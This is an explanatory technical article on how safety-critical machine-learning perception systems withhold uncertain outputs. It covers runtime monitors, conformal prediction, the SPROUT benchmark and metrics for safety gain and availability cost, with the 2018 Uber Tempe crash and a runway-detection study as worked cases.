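# The availability–reliability trade-off in safety-critical machine learning

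## What availability and reliability mean when a model can withhold its output

A machine learning component in a vehicle turns sensor data into descriptions that other software acts on, such as a pedestrian ahead, a runway's position in the image or a clear track. Some of these descriptions are wrong. Engineers can limit the harm by making the system withhold any output whose uncertainty is too high. This filter also removes some correct outputs, and a vehicle that receives too few outputs slows down, stops or hands control to a person. The availability–reliability trade-off is between how often a system provides an output (availability) and how far the outputs it does provide can be trusted (reliability).

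A system in this position was driving the test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car, run by Uber's self-driving division, was travelling at about 45 mph when she walked across the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates US transport accidents, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds or so, the label changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", the class for unknown objects. At each change the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it lay directly in the car's path.

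Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, who had been looking down and streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from triggering extreme manoeuvres. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. The software had released labels that it kept revising, then withheld a braking command without providing a safe alternative.

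### Classifiers, detectors and monitors

Developers build most perception components with supervised learning. They collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and adjust a model until it maps inputs to labels. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of an image labeled "pedestrian". A classifier returns one label for each input. A detector looks for several objects in the same image and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each. The score should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. A classifier's score is often just the probability it assigns to its top label.

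The simplest way to withhold outputs is to set a threshold on that score. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prediction with a score of 0.91. A threshold of 0.99 withholds it, while a threshold of 0.9 or 0.7 lets it through.

A model can give a wrong output a high score, which is why Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn against using raw scores to detect failures. In the Florence experiments, a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, gave wrong answers for between 6% and 13% of the inputs in three datasets, and an 80% threshold on the tree's own probabilities withheld none of the wrong answers.

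Designers therefore often add a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the model and releases or withholds each output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, how similar the input is to the training data, or the model's own behaviour. A system's coverage is the share of inputs for which it releases an output.

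### Availability, reliability and safety

Dependability engineers use the words "availability", "reliability" and "safety" more strictly than most machine learning papers do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. Availability is readiness for correct service, reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

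Trains illustrate how safety, availability and reliability differ. A train parked in its depot with the brakes on is safe but of no use to passengers. A train that breaks down for ten seconds in every hour is available 99.7% of the time, but its reliability is poor because it never runs for a whole hour without a failure.

The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. A designer can therefore accept some wrong outputs, as long as the vehicle's overall risk stays below that level.

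Under the strict definition of reliability as continuity of correct service, withholding an output does not improve reliability. Avižienis and colleagues count "no service at all" as a form of incorrect service, so a missing output breaks continuity just as a wrong one does, unless the specification allows for gaps. The name of the trade-off uses "reliability" in a looser machine learning sense, to mean how far one can trust an output that the system has released. In dependability terms, withholding an output can improve safety, but only if the vehicle has something safe to do without it.

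The availability of a transport service is the share of the required time in which the system provides that service, while coverage is the share of inputs for which the model gives an output. A system with 96% coverage may be available for more or less than 96% of the time, depending on how the withheld outputs cluster and how long the vehicle takes to recover from each gap.

### Why a missing output is easier to handle than a wrong one

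Dependability engineers distinguish content failures, in which information arrives but is wrong, from omission failures, in which it never arrives. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) argues that a safety-critical function should deliver either a correct result or no result, because the rest of the system can easily detect a missing result and react in time.

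The receiving computer can detect a missing message with only a clock and a schedule, but to detect a wrong one it needs another source for the right answer. In computer vision, there is often no good alternative to the neural network itself. An omission also looks the same whatever caused it, so engineers can design and test the response beforehand, which they cannot do for every possible wrong label in every possible place.

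Railway systems already tolerate short gaps in output. Khokhar and colleagues explain that railway components exchange messages in fixed cycles, and that the system treats a component as faulty if it sends nothing for many cycles in a row. Similarly, a classifier that reads road signs can skip an occasional image as long as it produces a correct reading early enough for the car to brake. Omissions are as easy to notice in aircraft as anywhere else, but they are much harder to deal with because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

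All of this assumes that the receiving software can tell an omission from an ordinary output, and with detectors it often cannot. A detector that misses a pedestrian returns a list of boxes without the pedestrian in it. If there was nobody else in view, the list is empty, and the planning software takes it to mean an empty road. This is a content failure, even though it looks like an absence. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call such cases silent failures. (The term invites confusion, because to a dependability engineer a "fail-silent" system is a well-behaved one that sends nothing when it fails.)

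A confidence threshold does little to catch objects that a detector misses. In *TRIM*, a study of detectors that use laser scans, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) note that a missed object may leave no candidate box, and so no score to compare with a threshold. They tried the detector's highest score in each frame as a warning sign, but it did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and more high-scoring objects.

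Detectors also routinely discard boxes that score below a cut-off, which Zimmermann and colleagues set at 0.5 and Yatbaz and colleagues at 0.1. Discarding a box around a real pedestrian turns a doubtful detection into a miss, so this filtering should not count as cautious withholding. To withhold an output usefully, the system has to mark the image, or part of it, as unusable.

### The four outcomes

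Any output is either correct or wrong, and the system either releases it or withholds it. Khokhar and colleagues write the four combinations as shares of all inputs:

| | Correct | Wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | α_w | ε_w | 1 − φ |
| Withheld | φ_c | φ_m | φ |
| Sum | α | ε | 1 |

Here α is the accuracy of the model on its own and ε is its error rate. The monitor splits each of them in two:

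- α = α_w + φ_c
- ε = ε_w + φ_m
- φ = φ_c + φ_m

The rejection rate φ is the share of outputs that the system withholds, so coverage is 1 − φ. It has two parts: φ_c, the correct outputs that the monitor withholds by mistake, and φ_m, the wrong outputs that it catches. The error that still gets through is ε_w. An ideal monitor would withhold every wrong output and no correct ones, so φ_m would equal the model's original error ε, and φ_c would be 0. Because the monitor can withhold answers but can't correct them, the share of all inputs that receive a correct answer with the monitor, α_w, never exceeds the share without it, α.

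Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and the designer is considering two settings for the monitor. Setting A withholds 100 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones. Setting B, which is stricter, withholds 170 wrong outputs and 1,830 correct ones.

| | Correct, released | Wrong, released | Correct, withheld | Wrong, withheld | Coverage | Error per released output | Error per input |
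|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9,800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Setting A | 9,500 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 96% | 1.04% | 1.00% |
| Setting B | 7,970 | 30 | 1,830 | 170 | 80% | 0.375% | 0.30% |
| Always withhold | 0 | 0 | 9,800 | 200 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

Setting A halves the number of errors and withholds 3 correct outputs for each error removed. Moving from A to B removes 70 more errors and withholds another 1,530 correct outputs, or about 22 for each error. The overall average for B is about 11, which understates the ratio for this last step. Any monitor that ranks outputs reasonably well should show this pattern, because the most doubtful outputs contain many errors, while the additional outputs withheld by a stricter setting are nearly all correct.

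The last two columns of the table divide the same number of wrong outputs by different totals. Error per released output is ε_w / (1 − φ), the probability that an output is wrong given that the system released it. Error per input is ε_w, the probability that the system releases an output that is wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the first quantity selective risk and the second generalized risk.

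Error per released output is the relevant figure for software that is about to act on one particular output. Error per input is more useful for counting the wrong outputs that reach a vehicle over a stretch of driving. If the model in the example processes ten images a second, 10,000 inputs take about 17 minutes. In that time, setting A releases 100 wrong outputs and setting B releases 30.

Either figure can mislead by itself. Suppose a monitor withholds half of all outputs at random. Error per input falls from 2% to 1%, which looks like an improvement, but error per released output stays at 2% because the monitor can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Now suppose a bad monitor withholds 2,000 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones out of 10,000. Error per input, which withholding can never increase, falls slightly to 1.9%, but error per released output rises to about 2.4%.

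Zimmermann and colleagues used their monitor to reject images in which the detector had probably missed someone. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% across all images without the monitor. The 84.5% figure excludes everyone in the rejected images, so it doesn't measure coverage.

The bottom row of the table shows a system that always withholds its output, with ε_w = 0 and φ_c = α. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a decision-maker that rejects everything is never wrong but also never useful. Error per released output is undefined for this system because there are no released outputs, while error per input is zero. A vehicle that never moves would therefore meet a safety target written only in terms of error per input. Ferreira and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem. Simple laser readings cannot distinguish pedestrians from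 moving vehicles, and an emergency braking system that for that reason stopped the car for every object it sensed would be too conservative to leave the car with acceptable availability.

How close a real monitor comes to the ideal depends heavily on the data. In one of the Florence experiments, a second classifier checked a decision tree's inputs. On data about faults in a metro system, the tree was wrong 12.6% of the time, and the checker withheld 12.6% of the outputs, nearly all of them errors. The same pair did much worse on records of network attacks. Errors fell from 12.3% to 2.6% of inputs, but the checker withheld 22.2% of the outputs, and more than half of those were correct. The metro result is about as good as withholding can get, and it would be unwise to expect the same in road vehicles.

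Missed objects are even harder to catch. Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor on 6,019 frames of driving data, including 918 bad frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. Their best version caught half of the bad frames while raising an alarm on 24% of the good ones, but catching 95% meant raising an alarm on 76% of the good ones. They offer the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal and do not propose withholding every flagged frame. Doing so at the 95% setting would withhold about four good frames for every bad one caught and reduce coverage to roughly 21%, and about 3.6% of the released frames would still contain a miss.

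## Choosing how to recognise and withhold uncertain outputs

A runtime monitor has no right answer to compare an output with, so it relies on signs that an error is likely. Dario and colleagues describe three types of monitor. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check the operating conditions, out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors compare the input with the training data, and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors check the model's internal values or its outputs. ODD and OOD monitors can reject an input before the model processes it, so a designer who uses all three types would normally run them in the order listed.

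### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements such as position, speed or weather with limits that engineers have written down. Dario and colleagues built one for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They specified the system for clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and a cone-shaped approach path. The monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply in flight. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles out or has rolled by more than 10 degrees.

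Engineers can verify and certify rules as simple as these, and they can also measure how well the rules work. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a model meant only for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope cases arise because the car has left the country, and a location check detects 99% of those, then the check alone detects 49.5% of out-of-scope cases. Developers can't calculate such a figure for a learned detector of unusual inputs. They can measure how often it rejects normal data, but not how often it catches abnormal data, because nobody has a representative sample of everything abnormal.

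An ODD monitor misses any condition that it does not measure. The runway data had no weather records, so the monitor could not enforce the requirement for clear daylight and accepted foggy images as long as the aircraft was in the right place. An ODD monitor also misses every error that the model makes inside the limits, and it rejects correct outputs when the model works outside them. Matching the limits to the data is also difficult. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset fell inside the specified approach path.

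Vehicles that repeat the same routes can learn some of their limits from experience. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a robot that used earlier visits to each place to estimate how well its pedestrian detector would perform there, then decided whether to operate autonomously. This approach would suit a train or a shuttle better than a robotaxi on an unfamiliar street.

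### Comparing the input with the training data

The OOD monitor in the runway system reduces each image to four numbers: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges in it. Dario and colleagues compute these for every training image. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, to each of the four sets of values and cut off the extremes, for instance the most unusual 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any number is outside its range. If each range leaves out 1% of the training images, the four together leave out up to 4%, so some ordinary images will fail the check.

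Ferreira and colleagues report that simple image statistics are good at detecting camera faults and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting changes in content. A photograph of an overturned truck on a sunny day may have much the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edges as one of an upright truck.

An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image and then tries to rebuild it, has a better chance of detecting such cases. After training on normal images, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning. But two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the autoencoder may badly rebuild an image that the monitored model can still handle correctly.

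### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

Every OOD monitor relies on the assumption that a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tests how far this holds by brightening images in steps from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. This series has no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected everything at a factor of 2 would discard about four correct outputs for every error it removed.

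One study tested how much a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would help. The researchers knew which images in their test sets were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those. The 54 test scenarios included objects of unknown classes, altered images, and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to make a network fail). The detector should do best with unknown classes, because the network is bound to get them wrong. Yet it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of those scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

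Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge any monitor by the wrong outputs it catches. Judging monitors this way changes which one looks best. Of the six they compared, a box-based monitor was clearly the most cautious when they counted wrong outputs caught, but not when they counted unfamiliar images caught.

Input checks still have two advantages. They do not depend on the model, so a separate team can develop them, and they work on corrupted images that also disrupt monitors inside the network. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on such images because they are rare in practice. This argument is weaker for a fleet of vehicles in a foggy city, where abnormal images can keep arriving for hours.

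### Why a network can be confidently wrong

The cheapest check on the model itself is a threshold on its confidence score. To see why this often fails, it helps to know where the score comes from. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into scores that add up to 1:

score of class i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

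With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the top score is 0.88. With logits of 10 and 0, it is 0.99995. So the score measures the gap between the logits, and a wide gap doesn't prove the answer is right. In many networks, the logits change linearly within each region of the input space, so moving further from the training data tends to widen the gap and push the score towards 1. Zoppi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

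The scores also have to add up to 1 over the classes the model was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training data had no class for dogs, so the whole score goes to wrong classes. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem, because developers usually split one dataset into training and test images, so the test images resemble the training images.

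The correct outputs that a confidence threshold rejects tend to be near the boundary between two classes, where the score is split. Temperature scaling, one of several methods intended to repair the score, divides all the logits by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing logits of 10 and 0 by 5, for example, lowers the top score to 0.88. With two classes, this leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so the designer could get the same result by moving the threshold. Ferreira and colleagues find that the repaired scores show promise for detecting unfamiliar or attacked inputs but are less effective at detecting the model's actual errors.

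### Looking inside the network

Box abstraction uses the values inside a network without converting them into a confidence score. In the runway system it works as follows:

1. The developers run the trained detector on its training images and record the logits behind each detection.
2. They keep only the records of correct detections.
3. They sort these into groups and note the smallest and largest value of each logit in each group. These limits form a box with as many dimensions as there are logits.
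4. In operation, the monitor releases a detection if its logits fall inside one of the boxes, and otherwise withholds it.

The second step, which Guérin and colleagues tested, is to leave out misclassified training images when setting the limits of the box. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and the internal values for these were often far from the rest. Suppose that some value lies between 2 and 5 for all correct outputs but is 9 for one misclassified image. Including that image stretches the box to 9 and lets through values between 5 and 9 as well. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of rejected outputs were wrong either way. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work.

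A box monitor misses errors whose internal values look normal. Like a confidence threshold, it also misses any object the detector overlooks completely. The correct outputs it rejects are mostly unusual ones, with values that no correct training example had.

Other monitors read different layers or compare several. Early layers hold detail about the raw data and later layers hold more of its interpretation, but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for choosing between them, and the best choice varies between datasets. For detectors that use laser scans, Yatbaz and colleagues cite evidence that early layers are more informative because their finer spatial detail suits sparse data.

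Some newer monitors also check whether the network has detected the features its output normally relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a position estimate if the network's internal representation lacks these features, because an image can look valid and produce a numerically confident output without containing them. Zimmermann and colleagues use outside knowledge instead. They train their monitor on labelled examples of missed people and use a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to catch failures in which the detector's own features appear normal.

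A developer who controls training can also build the rejection mechanism into the model and train the two together. This can improve performance on a specific task, but any later change to the mechanism requires retraining the whole model.

### Repeating the prediction and comparing frames

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to compare several answers for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a different random set of its units each time. An ensemble uses several separately trained networks. A wide spread in the answers suggests the output is unreliable. Both methods miss errors that all the runs or networks share, and they tend to reject correct outputs when the answers are split.

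Rahman and colleagues report that ensembles have repeatedly done well in comparisons of uncertainty estimates. However, they take a lot of computing time, since ten runs of a network need about ten times the computation of one. According to Ferreira and colleagues, provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow to compute in real time, and the approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

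Consistency checks use the stream of images from a vehicle's camera. A real object should not keep appearing and disappearing from one frame to the next, and a car should not turn into a bicycle. The checks can use rules written by experts or patterns learned from data, such as the usual size of a pedestrian at each position in the image. In Tempe, a check of this kind could have flagged the software's repeated changes to its label for the pedestrian.

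A consistency check cannot catch an error that persists, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in every frame. It may also reject correct outputs when the scene changes abruptly, as when someone steps out from behind a parked van. Comparing outputs with a second camera or a laser scanner avoids some of these problems, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that fitting extra sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective.

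### Conformal prediction, with an example

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, large enough to contain the correct one at a rate the designer chooses. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to decide which outputs to withhold. Its rule for two-class problems is to release an output only if the set contains exactly one label.

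Suppose a camera on a driverless train labels the track ahead as "clear" or "obstacle". The designer first needs a measure of how strange an image would be if a given label were right. One option is the distance from that image to the most similar training image with that label. The designer then takes 19 calibration images that were not used in training and computes this distance for each, using its true label. Say the distance is 1 for six images, 2 for five, 3 for four, and 4, 5, 6 and 9 for the remaining four.

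When a new image arrives, the monitor tries out both labels and computes a p-value for each:

p = (number of calibration distances at least as large as the new distance + 1) / (19 + 1)

A small p-value means the new image, if given that label, would be stranger than almost all the calibration images. If the designer allows an error rate ε of 10%, the monitor keeps every label with a p-value above 0.10.

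| New image | Distance if "clear" | p | Distance if "obstacle" | p | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.05 | {clear} | Released |
| B | 3 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.20 | {clear, obstacle} | Withheld as ambiguous |
| C | 11 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.05 | {} | Withheld as novel |

Image B resembles both kinds of training image, and image C resembles neither. A confidence score could easily fail to distinguish these cases, because it depends only on how the labels compare with each other.

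Whether an ambiguous set counts as a withheld output depends on what the receiving software can do with it. When there are only two labels, a set that contains both rules nothing out. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) therefore sends both ambiguous and empty sets to a person. With more labels, an ambiguous set can still be useful. A set of "car" and "truck" rules out a pedestrian, so the planning software could treat the object as a vehicle. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tests this approach in a toy driving task, where each label records whether there is something close ahead, to the left and to the right. The system chooses its action based on the whole set, without settling on one label. A set counts as released if the vehicle can act on it in this way, and as withheld if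 it triggers the fallback.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right label for at least 90% of new images on average, provided that they come from the same source as the calibration images. Fog that was absent from the calibration images breaks this condition. The actual percentage also varies between calibration sets, and 19 images are far too few in practice. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used 300 to 500.

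It is easy to read the 10% as the error rate of the released outputs, but it is the error rate of the sets. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right, so the remaining errors all fall on the single labels:

error per released output = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

If the designer asks for a 10% error rate and 1,000 images produce 30 empty sets, 600 single labels and 370 ambiguous sets, the error per released output is (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.60, or about 11.7%, which is above the target. The formula is exact when the system learns the right answer after every prediction, but approximate when the calibration set is fixed, as in a vehicle. Engineers can count empty sets and single labels in unlabelled recordings, which makes the formula practical to use.

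A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for rare, dangerous cases. If only 1% of images show an obstacle, a system that always answers "clear" is right 99% of the time but misses every obstacle. Calibrating each label separately solves this, because the guarantee then holds for obstacles on their own.

Conformal prediction does not make a weak model useful. In one experiment on the biodegradability of chemicals, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that no significance level ε gave a single label for more than about 40% of the inputs, so the system had to withhold its output for at least about 60% of them.

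### SPROUT: combining several measures

Since each of these signs misses some errors, a designer may want to combine them. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, tested a monitor called SPROUT that does this. It treats the classifier as a black box, which means that it can run the classifier and read its probabilities but needs no access to its internal values. SPROUT draws on nine uncertainty measures:

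- Two look only at the input. One counts how many of its features are outside their usual range, and the other is the rebuilding error of an autoencoder.
- Two use the classifier's probabilities: the top probability, and the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread.
- Four bring in other classifiers. They include the uncertainty of a simple Bayesian classifier and the classifier's agreement with one checker, with several checkers, and with many copies of a model that have each seen only part of the training data.
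- The last one checks whether the classifier gives the same label to the most similar training examples.

A second classifier, called the adjudicator, uses the uncertainty measures for each output to decide whether to release it. To train one for tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets and recorded each output's measures and whether it was correct, which gave more than 13 million examples. They then tested the adjudicator on five other datasets, and repeated the process with five different splits. The adjudicator takes only the uncertainty measures as input, not the original data, so engineers can reuse it on a new task.

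The benchmark covers 35 datasets, 31 of which consist of tables: 11 on network intrusions, 10 on attempts to fool biometric sensors, 7 on hardware failures and 3 on connected devices and industrial systems. The other four contain images of everyday objects, facial expressions, food and flowers, and none of them involves detecting pedestrians or runways.

SPROUT did best with a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model, on a dataset of network attacks called SDN20. The classifier was wrong for 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the outputs. These were all of the wrong outputs and only about 0.01% of the correct ones.

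Results on another network dataset, UNSW-NB15, were much weaker. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Zoppi and colleagues found that SPROUT halved a decision tree's errors, but only 60% of the outputs it withheld were wrong. It also withheld about 6% of the correct outputs, which lowered the share of inputs with a correct answer from 85.2% to 80.2%. With TabNet, a neural network, SPROUT withheld about as many outputs on the same dataset as TabNet had got wrong, but many errors still got through, so it withheld about one correct output for every wrong one it released.

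SPROUT cut the errors released by supervised classifiers for tabular data from as much as 40% of inputs to below 10% in every case shown. For image classifiers, the results depended heavily on the dataset. With AlexNet, an early image network, SPROUT caught about 80% of the errors on pictures of food, reducing them from 16.7% to 3.3% of inputs. It caught nearly all errors on pictures of everyday objects with few rejections, but only a small share of those on flowers and facial expressions. For unsupervised classifiers, which learn without labels, it caught at least half of the errors, though on one industrial dataset it never came close to catching them all.

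The adjudicator relied mainly on agreement between classifiers. For supervised classifiers on tabular data, measures comparing the classifier with others accounted for 87% of the total importance, and the two measures based only on the input accounted for 5%. For images, agreement accounted for 59% and the classifier's own probabilities for 33%. This fits the finding that an input's unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of errors. However, the test data mostly came from the same sources as the training data, so there was little for the input measures to detect.

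SPROUT made classification about four times slower for supervised classifiers on tabular data, and about five times slower for images and for unsupervised classifiers. If a camera delivers ten images a second, a classifier that normally needs 20 milliseconds per image would take about 100 milliseconds with SPROUT, which is the entire interval between frames.

For a vehicle, a more serious limitation is that SPROUT works on classifiers, so it does not directly help with objects that a detector has missed.

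### Matching the mechanism to the vehicle

Limits on model access and computing time rule out some mechanisms. A company that buys a perception model from a supplier may see only the model's outputs, and a small drone may not have the power to run several networks.

| Mechanism | Access needed | Extra computing time | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the operating conditions | Other sensors | Negligible | Engineers can verify it and measure its detection rate |
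| Image statistics | Input | Low | Detects bad weather and camera faults without using the model |
| Confidence threshold | Output scores | Negligible | Easy to add to an existing classifier |
| Box abstraction | Internal values and training data | Low | Needs no retraining |
| Dropout or ensembles | The model, or several models | One run per answer | Detects doubt that a single score hides |
| Conformal prediction | Scores or distances, and calibration data | Low if it reuses the model's scores | Gives a stated error rate for familiar conditions |
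| Consistency over time | A sequence of outputs | Low, but needs several frames | Detects unstable labels and flickering objects |
| SPROUT | Inputs, output probabilities and training data | Four to five times the classification time | Combines several signs around a black box |

The fallback then determines how many correct outputs the designer can accept losing. A road-sign reader can skip images, so it can use a strict input check and discard anything unusual. An aircraft on its final approach can tolerate fewer false rejections, which favours a monitor based on the model's own behaviour, such as box abstraction. On ordinary runway images, box abstraction rejected fewer than half as many correct outputs as either the ODD or the OOD monitor.

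The choice also depends on how much warning the fallback needs. A rule based on position can detect that a robotaxi is approaching the edge of its permitted area while there is still time to pull over. A consistency check triggers only after the outputs have begun to disagree, which may be too late if a person has to take over the controls.

The reason for a rejection can help determine the response. An ambiguous image may become clear as the vehicle gets closer, so it can make sense to slow down and look again. A scene unlike anything in the training data will probably still be unfamiliar in the next frame, so the vehicle should start its fallback sooner.

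## Measuring what a monitor removes and what it costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three scores for evaluating a candidate monitor. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard it leaves, and availability cost is the useful operation lost by using it. Researchers had previously used different measures for different tasks, and rarely stated the safety assumptions behind them.

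### The general definitions

The scores depend on what happens after the vehicle acts on an output. For each later moment, the designer assigns a safety reward, which is very low during a collision, and a mission reward, which might be 1 while the vehicle is running and 0 while it is stopped. The safety return S is the sum of the safety rewards from the next moment to the end of the journey, and the mission return M is the same sum for the mission rewards.

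The definitions compare a vehicle that uses the model alone, one that also has the monitor, and one whose model is always right:

- safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)
- residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)
- availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

Each average covers all the inputs the vehicle might receive in its operational design domain, weighted by how likely they are. If you add the safety gain to the residual hazard, the return with the monitor cancels out:

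safety gain + residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S without the monitor)

The right-hand side is the total hazard of the model on its own. It must be the same for every monitor tested on the same model and data, so readers can use it as a simple check on published results.

Safety gain can be negative, because withholding a correct output is sometimes dangerous. For example, a drone's monitor might reject a safe landing site when no other is within reach. Coverage and selective risk cannot represent this harm, which is one reason Guerin and colleagues wanted new scores.

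Nobody can calculate the averages exactly, because that would take a model of everything that could follow each output and a complete description of the operational design domain. Engineers instead estimate the returns with a simple rule and average them over a labelled test set, which they assume represents real operation.

### The scores as proportions of images

The simplest rule sets the safety return to 0 for a wrong output that the system releases, and to 1 in all other cases. It sets the mission return to 0 for a correct output that the system withholds, and to 1 in all other cases. The four possible outcomes then count as follows:

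- A wrong output that the monitor withholds raises the safety return from 0 to 1, so it adds 1 to the safety gain.
- A wrong output that the monitor releases leaves the safety return at 0, where a perfect model would have had 1, so it adds 1 to the residual hazard.
- A correct output that the monitor withholds lowers the mission return from 1 to 0, so it adds 1 to the availability cost.
- A correct output that the monitor releases adds nothing.

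Dividing the totals by the number of images gives three of the proportions defined earlier: safety gain (SG) is φ_m, residual hazard (RH) is ε_w and availability cost (AC) is φ_c. Three more useful figures follow from them:

- share of outputs withheld = SG + AC
- share of errors removed = SG / (SG + RH)
- error per released output = RH / (1 − SG − AC)

A monitor can be measured by the share of errors it removes and the share of outputs it withholds. Withholding outputs at random removes, on average, the same share of errors as of outputs, so a monitor is better than chance only if it removes a larger share of errors than the share of outputs it withholds.

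The simple rule treats all errors as equally dangerous, but they rarely are. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Engineers can account for this by assigning different safety returns to different errors. Suppose a model makes 10 serious errors with a hazard of 1 each and 90 minor ones with a hazard of 0.1 each, for a total hazard of 19. Monitor X withholds 60 of the minor errors, and monitor Y withholds 8 serious and 10 minor ones. Y catches only 18 errors to X's 60, but it removes more hazard, 9 units compared with 6.

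The rule also treats each image separately and doesn't account for what the vehicle does next. In a simulated pedestrian test where any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, Guerin and colleagues found a far greater loss of availability when they counted running time instead of images.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple proportions to score the three monitors of their runway system. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway in each image.

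An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. A box matched if the area it shared with the runway's true box was at least 0.7 of the total area the two covered. Most applications use 0.5, so some of the "wrong" boxes may have been in roughly the right place. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, or about 447.

A large share of these errors probably involved no box at all. Dario and colleagues report a precision of 86.9% (the share of boxes that were right) and a recall of 78.1% (the share of runways that the detector found). These figures imply that the detector drew about 1,990 boxes for 2,212 images, which leaves at least 220 images without one. Software on a landing aircraft expects to see a runway, so it could recognise an empty list as a missing output without any monitor. The scores nevertheless treat an empty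 list as a wrong output. (The published figures do not fit together perfectly. With one runway per image, a recall of 78.1% means that at least 21.9% of the images were wrong, slightly more than the 20.2% reported.)

The system releases an output only if all the active monitors accept it. With all three monitors, the safety gain was 0.097, the residual hazard 0.105 and the availability cost 0.311. The system therefore withheld its output for about 41% of the images (0.097 + 0.311) and removed 48% of the errors (0.097 / 0.202). It released outputs for the other 59% of the images, and 17.7% of those outputs were wrong.

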